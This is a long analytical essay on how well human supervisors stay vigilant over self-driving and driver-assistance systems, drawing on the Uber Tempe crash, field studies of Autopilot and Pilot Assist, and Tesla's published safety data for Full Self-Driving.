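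Vasquez's longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came only about 15 minutes into the trip, on the same stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. This differs from the pattern Mackworth found, in which detection fell off over half an hour. The NTSB found no evidence that she was tired. It seems more likely that she had come to expect less trouble over many runs than that her concentration ran out that night. The investigators attributed her distraction to automation complacency. That fits the general pattern, but streaming a television show is a more deliberate choice than neglecting gauges to work on assigned tasks, as the participants in Parasuraman's experiments did.

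### One driver instead of two

When Vasquez began her training, each Uber test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The other sat beside them and used a laptop to monitor the car's planned path and note anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It said a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person, and that the change let it put more cars on the road.

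According to the NTSB, the second person had been an extra pair of eyes and a reminder to the driver of what the job was. The driver now also had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet.

The effect of removing the second person is easy to underestimate. Suppose that a driver working alone misses 5% of hazardous errors, and that a passenger notices 80% of those and warns the driver in time. Together they miss 1%, so removing the passenger makes the miss rate five times as high, even if the driver is as careful as before. If the driver also relaxes when alone and begins to miss 10%, the miss rate is ten times as high. These numbers are invented, and the real benefit of a passenger is probably smaller, because both people may overlook the same error on a dark road, a warning takes time, and Uber's second person was often looking at a laptop.

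A safety record from the two-person period does not show that the one-person period was as safe, even if the car, the route and the driver all stayed the same. Uber's 50,000 trips come to about 560,000 miles if each was a full lap, which is 11 times the distance California now requires of a light vehicle in testing with a driver. But some of those trips probably had two people on board, and without separate figures for the two periods, the total is weak evidence of what one person would catch.

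Bruce Landsberg, then vice chairman of the NTSB, called the staffing decision complacency in a statement added to the agency's report. He said Uber decided it could do without a dedicated observer because the tests were going so well. A good record can make a company less careful, much as it makes a driver less watchful.

### Video that supervisors rarely checked

Uber could have found out that Vasquez was looking at her phone. Every car had a camera pointing at the driver, and checking that the cameras worked was part of the inspection before each trip, so she presumably knew that hers was recording. But supervisors seldom looked at the video, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash. Uber had 16 supervisors for 254 test drivers in Tempe.

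Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found that 18 drivers had broken its ban on using phones. It fired nine and retrained the other nine, although its written policy was to dismiss anyone caught using a phone while operating a car. Uber kept records only of checks that found a violation, so phone use could have been widespread or rare. But Uber knew before the crash that some of its drivers were looking at their phones.

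Vasquez had a clean disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The award criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which did not require anyone to check whether she was watching the road.

The expectation that people behave better when observed may therefore not hold for test drivers who learn that nothing follows from what the camera records. Drivers in two test programmes with the same equipment and rules could still differ greatly in how attentive they are, depending on whether anyone watches the video.

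The Tempe crash shows that a trained, paid overseer of a prototype can stop watching during a test, so test results do not necessarily come from unusually careful people. If testers' attention is already poor, ordinary users might do no worse. The crash provides no way to check this, because no member of the public was doing the same job in the same car. Investigators measured the 34% on a single trip, which they studied because it ended in a death, so the figure cannot be taken to represent Uber's drivers in general.

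### The dispute over blame

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine. By regulation, the agency's investigations do not assign blame or legal liability, but many readers will take "probable cause" as a finding of fault.

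In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, a human-factors specialist who has worked as an expert witness, accepts most of the investigators' analysis but rejects their conclusion. He asks how they could explain at length that people are bad at monitoring reliable machines and then name the person doing the monitoring as the cause. Uber had far more time and knowledge to prevent the crash than Vasquez did. It removed the second person from the car and did not review the video, and Green thinks it set her up to fail. He suspects that investigators named her as the cause because she was the last person who could have changed the outcome. If so, they applied this rule inconsistently, since Herzberg's actions and the software's failure came just as late.

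This is a strong argument about where to look for remedies, because replacing Vasquez with another driver under the same conditions would have left the risk much the same. It is less convincing as a claim that she had no real choice. She started the show before the drive began, and Uber's rules prohibited phones. The research on complacency can establish at most that lapses become likely, and setting up a screen is a different kind of lapse from glancing out of the side window for four seconds.

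Green also calls the explanation circular, arguing that investigators inferred complacency from the crash and then used it to explain the crash. But they had video of the operator looking away long before Herzberg appeared, and laboratory experiments have measured complacency without inferring it from a crash.

The largest factual disagreement is about whether looking at the road would have helped. Green maintains that very few people supervising a reliable self-driving car would have avoided Herzberg, given the darkness, her dark clothes, the unlikely place and the slower responses that passive monitoring produces. On this view, Vasquez's distraction made no difference to the outcome. The 2.7 seconds she had after the curve are evidence against this, but not conclusive, because nobody knows how long an attentive driver would have taken to notice Herzberg. The claim also weakens Green's case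 against Uber, because if most drivers would have hit Herzberg even while watching the road, Uber's failure to keep Vasquez's eyes on it matters much less as a cause.

People in driving studies are unusually alert because they know they are being studied, so Green expects attention to drop far more over hours and days of real use than those studies find. The Tempe crash is consistent with this, but neither Green nor the investigators measured the difference.

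Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, having decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. According to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*, the original charge against her was negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of a year in prison. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, as reported in Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

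### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour, and again put two people in each car. The person in the driver's seat now only had to watch the road and take over if needed, while the passenger handled the tablet and helped with monitoring.

When a driver looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. New rules required a break after two hours instead of 4.5 and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. Employees also had to sign the phone policy as a separate document, whereas before it had been part of a longer booklet.

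Uber also changed the car. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber removed the one-second pause and let the car brake hard to soften a collision it could not prevent. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the September 2018 software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

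Because Uber made so many changes at once, a better record afterwards could not have shown which of them had worked. The lower speed alone would have made a large difference, since a car needs only about a third as much distance to stop from 25 miles per hour as from 44. The NTSB judged that the second person and the real-time monitoring "begins to address" the problems of oversight. But it gave no figures on how often drivers looked away before and after the new cameras, which one would need to tell whether vigilance had improved.

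### How other programmes keep drivers alert

The same month the NTSB adopted its findings, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, published a voluntary guide to selecting, training and supervising test drivers. AVSC (2019) advises companies to choose people who like new technology but are not "naively confident" in it, and who expect the car to fail. Drivers may not use personal devices at all, and passengers may not use theirs while the car is driving itself. Companies should monitor drivers' alertness and where they are looking, either with immediate warnings or by reviewing recordings periodically. Uber's old cameras could have met the standard for periodic review if supervisors had used them.

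AVSC recommends at least a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving. This is much stricter than Uber's old limit but still four times Bainbridge's half-hour, which may not apply to busy city streets. AVSC leaves companies to adjust the interval to the difficulty of the roads and the maturity of the car.

Training includes fault injection, in which instructors make the automation fail on a closed course and the driver must take over. Refresher courses repeat it because drivers rarely need these skills on the road. This resembles the bursts of frequent targets that helped Wolfe and colleagues' searchers. But a driver on a closed course knows that faults are coming, and it is unclear whether the extra alertness lasts through weeks of uneventful driving.

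AVSC recognises that the driver's job becomes harder as failures become rarer, because drivers must stay alert for longer with nothing to correct. Even so, it recommends two people per car only in the early stages of testing, when errors are common and a lone driver has the most reason to pay attention. It expects camera monitoring to matter more as the car improves. The cameras could make up for the loss of the second person, provided someone acts on what they show.

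Pennsylvania's guidance, written partly in response to the Tempe crash, asked companies testing above 25 miles per hour to use either two people in the front seats or a single driver with enhanced training. The guidance was voluntary, but the NTSB reported in 2019 that every company testing in the state was using two people.

In 2022 Waymo published a framework for preventing fatigue among its test drivers, monitoring for it and reducing the risk when it occurs. Fatigue and complacency need different remedies. Vasquez had had time for seven hours of sleep and had been driving for about 45 minutes, so stricter rules on rest would probably not have saved Herzberg. Monitoring can help with both problems, however, because a camera that detects closed eyes can also detect a driver looking at a phone.

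Test drivers give a more encouraging account. *Work with AI and Work for AI* (Chu, Zong and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 26 current and former test drivers from eight Chinese companies. Twenty-four said they had to pay much more attention when supervising a self-driving car than when driving themselves. Few had noticed their attention fading, and some felt it sharpened the longer they drove.

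Several things may have made these drivers more alert than Vasquez. They usually drove for no more than an hour at a time, on unpredictable city streets. Their own safety was at stake, and eight of them said that their companies would punish or fire them over an accident. The cars also kept changing. One driver explained that engineers only roughly described what was different in a new version, so drivers had to concentrate to discover its faults. This fits Parasuraman's experiments, which suggest that people watch a machine more closely when its reliability varies.

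But the interviews recorded what drivers said about their attention, and nobody measured it. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may have been reluctant to admit to neglecting their duties. The tablet's records contradicted what Vasquez told investigators about her own attention. The 18 Uber drivers who broke the phone rule might also have described themselves as attentive if an interviewer had asked.

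According to the interviews, the catch rate also depends on what the company tells its drivers to do. Some companies wanted drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble, while others asked them to wait so that engineers could see how the car would behave. Most drivers followed these instructions when the risk seemed low and ignored them in an emergency. Waiting produces better data and fewer takeovers to report, but leaves less time to correct an error that turns out to be dangerous. Two drivers who watch the road equally closely can therefore have different catch rates.

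## Ordinary drivers supervising automation, from Google's 2013 trial to today's owners

In 2013, five years before the Tempe crash, Google lent a few employees with long commutes prototype cars that could drive themselves on the highway. The employees had to watch the road and take over if anything went wrong. These employees were more like future customers than professional test drivers.

John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, described the trial in a speech that Jalopnik covered in *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*. Employees could take their hands off the wheel, but they had to stay alert and keep their eyes on the road at all times. Google told them it would watch them through cameras in the car and take the car away from anyone who broke the rules.

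The cameras filmed employees texting, using a laptop, putting on makeup and falling asleep, at speeds of up to 56 miles per hour (Dave, 2017, *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*). In a June 2017 article on Arkansas Online, two former Google engineers said that employees had climbed into the back seat, climbed out of an open window and kissed while the car was moving. A Waymo spokesman disputed their account, but said that an employee had rummaged in the back seat for a laptop.

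These employees knew that the car was an unfinished prototype and that Google was filming them, and a crash could have killed them. Some of them still stopped watching within a few weeks. Overseers should be more careful in a test than in deployment partly because they are being watched and expect failures, but those conditions did not keep all of these employees attentive.

But the trial was small and Google published no data from it. Nobody outside the company knows how many employees broke the rules, how much of the time they looked away, or whether they missed any errors. One employee fell asleep at the wheel, but the others could have been watching well. People also text and doze off in cars with no automation, and Google didn't report how the same employees behaved when they drove themselves. Waymo first showed the videos publicly in 2017, when it was promoting cars that needed no driver,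 so it had a commercial reason to tell the story.

Google's trial, which lasted a few weeks and involved a handful of people, can't establish Jalopnik's conclusion that systems of this kind must be either too buggy to be useful or good enough that drivers trust them too much. For example, the trial provides little evidence about cars that respond as soon as the driver looks away, because Google's threat seems to have depended on someone reviewing the video.

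A couple of days after the nap, Google decided to develop only technology that would not need a person to take over. Krafcik explained that people who stop watching "have lost contextual awareness", so they have to work out what is happening on the road before they can respond. Although Google had given up on ordinary drivers as overseers, its trained test drivers continued to supervise its cars in California, where they made the 69 safety takeovers of 2014 and 2015.

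### Learning to live with the reminders

Other companies did sell cars that drivers had to supervise. Tesla's Autopilot is a supervised driving system (Level 2), which steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road throughout. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who had never used such a system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research group, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collaborated on the study. Each volunteer had 90 minutes of training and then used a 2020 Tesla Model 3 as their own car for a month, while cameras recorded their face, hands and view of the road.

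The car monitored attention by checking for a slight turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for long enough, it flashed a silent message on the central display. If the driver did not respond, a tone sounded up to 15 seconds later. If the driver still did not respond, the tone became continuous, the car slowed down, and Autopilot was disabled for the rest of the trip.

Over 12,161 miles on Autopilot, the cars issued 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. The pattern changed over the month:

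| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

Drivers had learned how long they could leave the wheel alone before a silent reminder escalated. They let the reminder appear more often but rarely let it escalate, and once it ended, they took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner than in the first week. A few reminders ended when the driver nudged the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. Like Shackel, who counted the clicks of Mackworth's clock instead of watching it, these drivers satisfied the system's check without watching the road.

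It is less clear that the drivers looked away from the road more. In the video around silent reminders, the share of time they spent glancing down or over the shoulder rose by 9 percentage points from week 1 to week 4, but the share spent glancing at the central display fell by 8 points, so the share spent looking at the road probably fell by only about a point. The share spent on activities unrelated to driving, such as handling a phone, rose by 9 points.

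Those figures cover only the reminders and the ten seconds before and after each one, so they don't measure how attentive the drivers were for the rest of the trip. We can also learn little about a typical driver from the lockouts, because one person had 12 of the 16. The drivers were getting used to a new car as well as to Autopilot, so some of the change might have happened without automation.

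### Phones, familiarity and the comparison with manual driving

Comparing the same people with the automation on and off helps with that last problem. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, with ten volunteers in a Volvo S90. The car's Pilot Assist, like Autopilot, steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. The longer the volunteers used it, the more likely they became, relative to manual driving, to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. With adaptive cruise control alone, which controls speed but not steering, they did these things no more than in manual driving.

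The figures that reached the public were more dramatic. In a correction to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), IIHS reported that after a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as at the start. They were also more than three times as likely to show any sign of inattention, either handling electronics or letting go of the wheel. Even a 17-fold increase can leave a behaviour rare. In a larger study of the same model, people had both hands off the wheel for less than 1% of their highway driving.

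That larger study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), followed 29 Boston-area drivers in three groups for four weeks each. By the last two weeks, all three groups were more likely to do something distracting with their hands and eyes, or to drive hands-free, with Pilot Assist than without it. This developed over time in the first two groups, but the third was highly distracted with Pilot Assist from the beginning. Drivers in the third group held a phone for 9% of their highway driving, compared with 2% or less in the other groups.

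Training may explain part of the difference. Researchers taught the first two groups mainly about the system's limitations, but told the third group about its benefits and demonstrated it on the road. Companies usually train test drivers the first way, while car dealers have good reason to prefer the second. However, the third group also had newer software, different warnings and a different minimum for weekly driving. It had only nine people, so one or two habitual phone users could account for much of the gap.

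Estimates of these drivers' overall distraction depend on what is counted. Drivers spent 12% to 23% of highway driving time, depending on the group, on tasks involving the hands and eyes, including eating and grooming. Malay Mail (2024) reports that drivers were distracted 30% of the time, a figure that may cover only driving with Pilot Assist on, or may include singing and conversations with passengers.

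A University of Utah study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a charity linked to American motoring clubs, reached a more favourable conclusion. *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) followed people with no experience of these systems. Participants first drove two stretches of highway, with and without automation, while a researcher in the car measured their attention. They then commuted in the car for six to eight weeks and repeated the first session.

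In the first session, the behavioural measures suggested that people paid more attention to their surroundings with the automation on than when driving manually. Weeks later, attention with automation had fallen on the easier of the two highways. This is some of the better evidence that familiarity matters, because the same people repeated the same procedure, with an observer beside them both times. But recordings of their brain activity showed no such fall, so the finding depends on trusting the behavioural measures over the brain recordings.

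On their commutes, participants used the automation more than 70% of the time. As the weeks passed, the car warned them more often, and they did more things unrelated to driving. This increase did not differ reliably between automated and manual driving, so the automation may not have caused it. Perhaps people relaxed as the car became familiar, or stopped thinking about the cameras. The Volvo drivers, by contrast, became less attentive with automation than without it.

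Even that comparison has a weakness, because drivers choose when to switch the automation on. The Utah participants used it less when driving was more demanding. If Volvo drivers did the same, they would have had more chances to pick up a phone with Pilot Assist on, even if the system itself had no effect on their attention.

### The Autopilot drivers who did not miss

The best evidence that ordinary drivers can stay vigilant comes from an earlier MIT study of Autopilot, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman and colleagues, 2019). It looked at how drivers responded to trouble on the road, which is closer to a catch rate than counts of glances or phone calls are. Annotators reviewed 18,928 occasions when Autopilot switched off and identified 8,729 "tricky situations". Several people then judged each situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time, and they concluded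 that the driver had in every case.

In *MIT Study*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, Rei reports that the drivers covered 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them on Autopilot. In about 91% of the tricky situations, they acted before the problem had developed, and in 4.5% they responded promptly once it had. The rest fell into an "other" category. If the cases were independent, finding no late responses in some 8,700 would mean, with 95% confidence, that the rate of late responses was below one in 2,900.

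But the annotators found these situations by looking at occasions when Autopilot switched off. They had nothing to review if a driver failed to notice an error, Autopilot stayed on and nothing bad happened. The study could therefore detect late responses much better than failures to respond, and Google's simulations of its test drivers' takeovers had the same problem.

A crash would have revealed a missed error. The data include no crashes, but the most dangerous errors may have been so rare that drivers could have been prone to miss them without crashing. The drivers covered about 112,500 miles on Autopilot. In 2014 and 2015, Google's prototypes made errors that would have caused a crash without driver intervention roughly once per 33,000 miles. At that rate, Autopilot would have made three or four such errors, and drivers who missed 30% of them would still have had about a 36% chance of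 finishing without a crash. Autopilot's actual rate could have been higher or lower, but unless that rate is known, the absence of crashes can't establish that drivers had a very low miss rate.

The drivers were also not typical. In The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, the journalist Edward Niedermeyer points out that people who borrowed MIT's cars had passed criminal and driving record checks and received more training than most buyers. Others drove their own Teslas and volunteered after seeing flyers or posts on Tesla forums. He suspects such enthusiasts would drive carefully for a study that might vindicate the company. He also discloses that a falling-out with Fridman affected his view of the research.

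One commenter under Rei's post, who described having taken part, said they remembered the cameras only about 1% of the time. This is one person's recollection, but Google's employees don't seem to have kept their cameras in mind either. If people soon forget they are being filmed, a long study may be a fairly good guide to how they drive unobserved, and the selection of volunteers would be the bigger concern.

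The MIT researchers suggested that drivers stayed alert because they had learned what Autopilot couldn't do, and because trouble was frequent enough to stop them from trusting it too much. The figures support the second explanation, since a tricky situation came up about every 13 miles, far more often than the rare signals that people respond to poorly in the laboratory. If frequent trouble is what kept drivers alert, the result is specific to the Autopilot of that time. Fewer than a quarter of the cars had even Tesla's second-generation hardware, and a better system would give drivers fewer reminders that it can fail.

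### Recent studies on the road

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (November 2026), Wang and Zhou collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. The recordings came from openpilot, open-source software that can either drive a car or record what its factory-installed system is doing. After excluding planned manoeuvres such as turns, lane changes and stops at red lights, Wang and Zhou analysed the remaining 6,206 takeovers.

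In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver acted while the system was still on. This is weaker evidence that drivers noticed trouble by themselves than it first appears, because in many cars pressing the brake switches the automation off, so the driver's action will often come first by design.

Wang and Zhou also calculated the time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. For example, a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of four seconds. In 2,031 takeovers, the gap was still closing when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision came in the five seconds after the switch rather than the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after they had taken over.

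The danger therefore often continues after a takeover, and counting a late takeover as a caught error may be too generous. But the figures don't show that these drivers were inattentive, because braking takes time to work even for someone who was watching, and the recordings did not include where drivers were looking. People who contribute their drives to an openpilot project may also know more about automation than most owners.

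Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues studied eight Dutch professional driving assessors in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* In November 2024, the assessors rode through real traffic jams in a car that appeared to have Level 3 automation, which doesn't require users to watch the road. A hidden driver actually controlled the car, while the participant sat in the back behind a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road.

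The assessors kept checking the traffic anyway. They took control 43 times without any request from the car, often because they had seen a problem coming. Few overseers would be as careful as these, and the experiment made them more careful still. They were told to monitor the system, an experimenter sat next to them, and they had to say aloud what they were noticing. Describing the traffic for an hour leaves little opportunity to think about anything else. A developer who tested a car this way would learn what expert drivers can do with it, but not much about how its customers will behave.

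### Raffi Krikorian's crash

Raffi Krikorian, who used to run Uber's self-driving division, has experience of both testing and ordinary use. In *My Self-Driving Car Crash* (2026), an essay for *The Atlantic*, he describes how his own Tesla hit a wall while he was supervising its Full Self-Driving system. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026), a blog post about the essay, quotes most of his account. His team at Uber had trained test drivers in when and how to intervene, and he says that its early pilot programmes had no injuries in his two years there.

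Krikorian first used Full Self-Driving mainly on highways. Then he tried it on a local road, where it worked well enough that he made a habit of it. He had used the system for three years when, during a turn, the steering wheel jerked one way and then the other, and the car slowed unexpectedly. He turned the wheel to take over, and the car hit a wall. His memory of the crash is hazy, and he doesn't know what the system was doing or why.

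The driver's account of the crash illustrates how an owner's use of a system can spread to harder roads as trust grows, without anyone deciding that the owner is ready, whereas a test driver normally goes where the company sends them. The account also suggests that knowing about complacency is not enough to avoid it, since few owners could have known more about it than he did. But the crash can't show that complacency causes accidents, or even that it caused this one. The software might have been about to hit the wall, or it might have recovered if he had left it alone. He may have reacted late, or promptly but in the wrong way.

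Krikorian supports his argument with an IIHS finding that people were more than six times as likely to look at their phones after a month with adaptive cruise control. The figure probably comes from ten drivers of a Range Rover Evoque in the institute's 2020 study. IIHS later dropped the Evoque data from that analysis because it had not been checked in the same way as the corrected Volvo data. Reagan and colleagues reported that the corrected Volvo results showed no such problem with cruise control alone. So research on systems that also steer would have supported his argument better.

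### Why test drivers and owners are hard to compare

It is tempting to line up the figures for test drivers and ordinary drivers and see who did better. Two pairs of numbers look comparable:

| | Test drivers | New Tesla drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to respond to an alert | 0.83 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Time spent looking away from the road | 34% | 23% |

Neither measure allows a sound comparison, although test drivers were three times as quick by the first and less attentive than beginners by the second. California's test drivers took 0.83 seconds to assume control after an alert that the automation was ending. The drivers studied by Mueller and colleagues took 2.6 seconds to put a hand back on the wheel after a silent message that they might not have seen and could safely ignore for several seconds.

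The 34% covers only Vasquez's last trip in Tempe and counts only glances down towards the console. The 23% is an average across 14 people during the ten seconds before a reminder. They were probably less attentive in those seconds than in the rest of their driving, since a reminder meant the car had not detected a hand turning the wheel.

Even if test drivers and owners were measured in the same way, they would be supervising different systems. Some cars let the driver adjust the steering while the automation stays on, and others switch the automation off as soon as the driver steers. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used such systems. Owners whose cars shared the steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would leave the steering to the car in situations that would make most people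 nervous. These are stated intentions from people who had chosen different brands, but they suggest that part of any gap between test drivers and owners could come from the car.

Roads and trip lengths also differ. Uber's test drivers in Tempe could repeat a fixed route for up to 4.5 hours without a break, while the first 20 Volvo volunteers had at least half an hour of highway on each commute. Most owners can also switch the automation off when driving becomes difficult, as the Utah participants tended to do. Those who do would face fewer errors, and probably different kinds of errors, than a test driver who must stay in automated mode to see what the car does. A company's overall crash rate per mile, such as the one Tesla publishes for its fleet, reflects all of these differences as well as any difference in vigilance.

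Test drivers and today's owners both have the advantage of years of driving without automation. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* imagines a future car that needs its driver only once every 15,000 miles, or less than once a year for many people. Someone who had always owned such a car would have driven perhaps 50 times in their life. Tests on experienced drivers could not predict how well that person would take over. This applies Bainbridge's point about the skills of former manual operators to driving.

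A direct comparison would put the same people, or at least the same cars, in both settings. One dataset comes close. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) uses eye-tracking data from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles, recorded between February 2022 and February 2023. Some trips were part of test procedures, and on others employees were commuting or driving for pleasure. The paper uses the data to check a computer model of how long drivers glance at the car's touchscreen. The model slightly overestimated the length of these glances with lane centring on and underestimated it with lane centring off, so the automation changed real drivers' glances less than the model predicted. But the paper does not separate the test drives from the other trips, so it does not show whether people in the same cars watched the road more closely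 when watching it was their job.

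## Tesla's safety evidence from engineering drivers, owners and robotaxi monitors

Tesla has published data on both professional test drivers and ordinary owners supervising versions of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. The system makes turns and changes lanes under the driver's supervision. Some of this conflicts with European rules on driver assistance, so Tesla applied for exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows new technology that is at least as safe as the rules require. Tesla wanted the car to stop prompting drivers to put their hands on the wheel, as long as a camera could check where they were looking. It also wanted the car to be allowed to start a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, even while warning the driver to pay attention.

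Tesla presents its safety evidence in *Article 39*, an online dashboard of eight studies. The European data on FSD come from Tesla's own trained drivers, because European owners couldn't use FSD yet. The data on owners supervising FSD come from North America.

### Zero collisions with trained drivers

Tesla reports on its dashboard that its engineering drivers covered over 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries without a collision due to the system's performance. Another part of the dashboard gives the distance as 993,940 miles, presumably because Tesla updated only one of the figures. A collision here means a crash that sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint, or that changes the car's speed by at least 8 kilometres per hour within 150 milliseconds.

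Zero collisions can still be compatible with a fairly high collision rate. If collisions happen at random at a steady rate, then:

chance of no collisions = e^(−rate × miles)

The chance of seeing no collisions falls to 5% when the collision rate times the miles driven is about 3. So after n miles without a collision, the highest rate compatible with the data at 95% confidence is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 793,000 miles, that is about one collision per 264,000 miles.

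European owners driving Teslas manually do better than that. Weighted to match the mix of roads in the FSD tests, their collision rate is about one per million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have about a 35% chance of driving 993,940 miles without a collision. The test was therefore too short to show that FSD with a trained driver was as safe as an ordinary owner driving manually, let alone safer.

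The trained drivers may also be a large part of why there were no collisions. They drove another 1.95 million miles in Europe by hand, to collect training data for the software, and had no collisions on those miles either. The upper limit that the rule of three gives for the collision rate applies only to drivers as careful as these. If owners missed five times as many of the car's errors, that limit would rise to one collision per 53,000 miles.

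The car did make errors for the drivers to correct. Tesla also sent FSD around fixed routes in six European cities 611 times, covering about 14,200 miles. Of the more than 230,000 encounters Tesla scored with junctions, crosswalks and other road features, the car failed 2,267, meaning the driver had to step in to keep the drive safe or legal. Traffic lights accounted for 846 of the failures, and the car failed 7% of its encounters with stop signs.

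One intervention may have counted as several failures, for example at a junction with both a traffic light and a crosswalk. Even if each intervention accounted for three failures, the drivers stepped in about once every 19 miles, on routes that Tesla had chosen to be difficult. Tesla reports that none of these encounters was safety-critical. But the dashboard includes no simulations of what would have happened without the driver, like those Google ran for its 69 takeovers. An error that the driver overlooked could also have counted as a pass.

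Tesla trains its engineering drivers to use FSD with as little human input as possible, and argues that their data therefore show the software's true performance. This makes some sense for hard braking by the car, but not for honking, which Tesla also measures. The engineering drivers honked 80% to 87% less often than owners driving by hand. But only the driver can sound the horn, as Tesla acknowledges, so the difference may reflect the drivers' training rather than the software.

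### Looking before a lane change

Tesla's most direct evidence on attention comes from 28,307 lane changes by the European engineering drivers, 16,013 of them with FSD and the rest by hand. For the five seconds before the car crossed the line, a camera estimated ten times a second where the driver was looking. Tesla counted a relevant check if the driver looked at least once at a side mirror, a side window, the rear-view mirror or the car's screen.

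| Direction of lane change | Share with a check, FSD | Share with a check, manual |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 92.4% | 90.7% |
| Right | 91.8% | 81.4% |

Tesla calls this "strong evidence against overreliance or complacency". It suggests that these drivers kept looking around when FSD changed lanes, but it is much weaker evidence that they would catch the car's errors.

The test is easy to pass because a single glance at the screen counts, and the screen shows the map and music as well as any nearby traffic it can display. In 21% to 26% of lane changes, the driver was already looking somewhere that counted when the five seconds began. If a driver's gaze moved at random once a second and landed on one of these places a quarter of the time, the driver would record a relevant check before 82% of lane changes. Real gaze is not random, but this calculation shows that a figure near 90% need not mean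 that most drivers checked deliberately.

A lane change is also a poor moment to look for complacency, because the turn signal alerts the driver that something is about to happen. In the Tempe crash, the driver had no cue to look up. Complacency also develops with experience, but Tesla doesn't break down the results by how long each driver had used FSD. It also doesn't say how many drivers took part. The share of checks it reports is a percentage of lane changes, not "over 90% of drivers" as it writes, so a few inattentive drivers could account for most of the failures.

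Even if the engineering drivers were highly vigilant, owners might not be, because Tesla does not select or train them in this way. Tesla says it also sent regulators a document on people without this training who drove the cars in its ride-along programme, and that their results were consistent. Those results would be a better test of owners, but Tesla did not include the data in the dashboard. A short demonstration drive, probably with an employee in the car, would also reveal little about how vigilant someone is after using FSD every day for a year.

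### Collisions among owners

The North American data avoid many of these problems because they record what happened when owners supervised FSD on their own trips, so there is no need to guess how owners differ from test drivers.

Tesla compared owners using FSD with owners driving manually in Teslas with automatic emergency braking and other active safety features. The table shows major collisions per million miles from January to October 2025. A collision counts as major if it set off an airbag or similar restraint.

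| Type of road | FSD | Manual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% |
| Arterial road | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% |
| Urban collector road | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% |
| Local street | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% |

The FSD figures cover 1.9 billion miles and 382 major collisions, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Minor collisions were 48% to 59% less common with FSD.

The more serious difficulty is that owners choose when to use FSD. Tesla separated the data by type of road, but says it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. These could matter a great deal. Suppose that 10% of the miles on some type of road are difficult, with ten times the collision risk of the others. Owners who drive all of those miles by hand would have an average risk 1.9 times that of the easy miles. If other owners used FSD only on the easy miles,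 and it made no difference to safety there, their collision rate with FSD would still be 47% lower, which is within the range Tesla found. The Utah participants studied by Strayer and colleagues did use automation less when driving was demanding, but nobody knows whether FSD owners do so to this extent.

The FSD and manual groups may also differ in their cars and drivers. Tesla limited the FSD group to cars with its newer hardware but apparently did not do the same for the manual group, and people who buy FSD may drive differently from other Tesla owners. Tesla describes the results as associations, not as estimates of FSD's causal effect.

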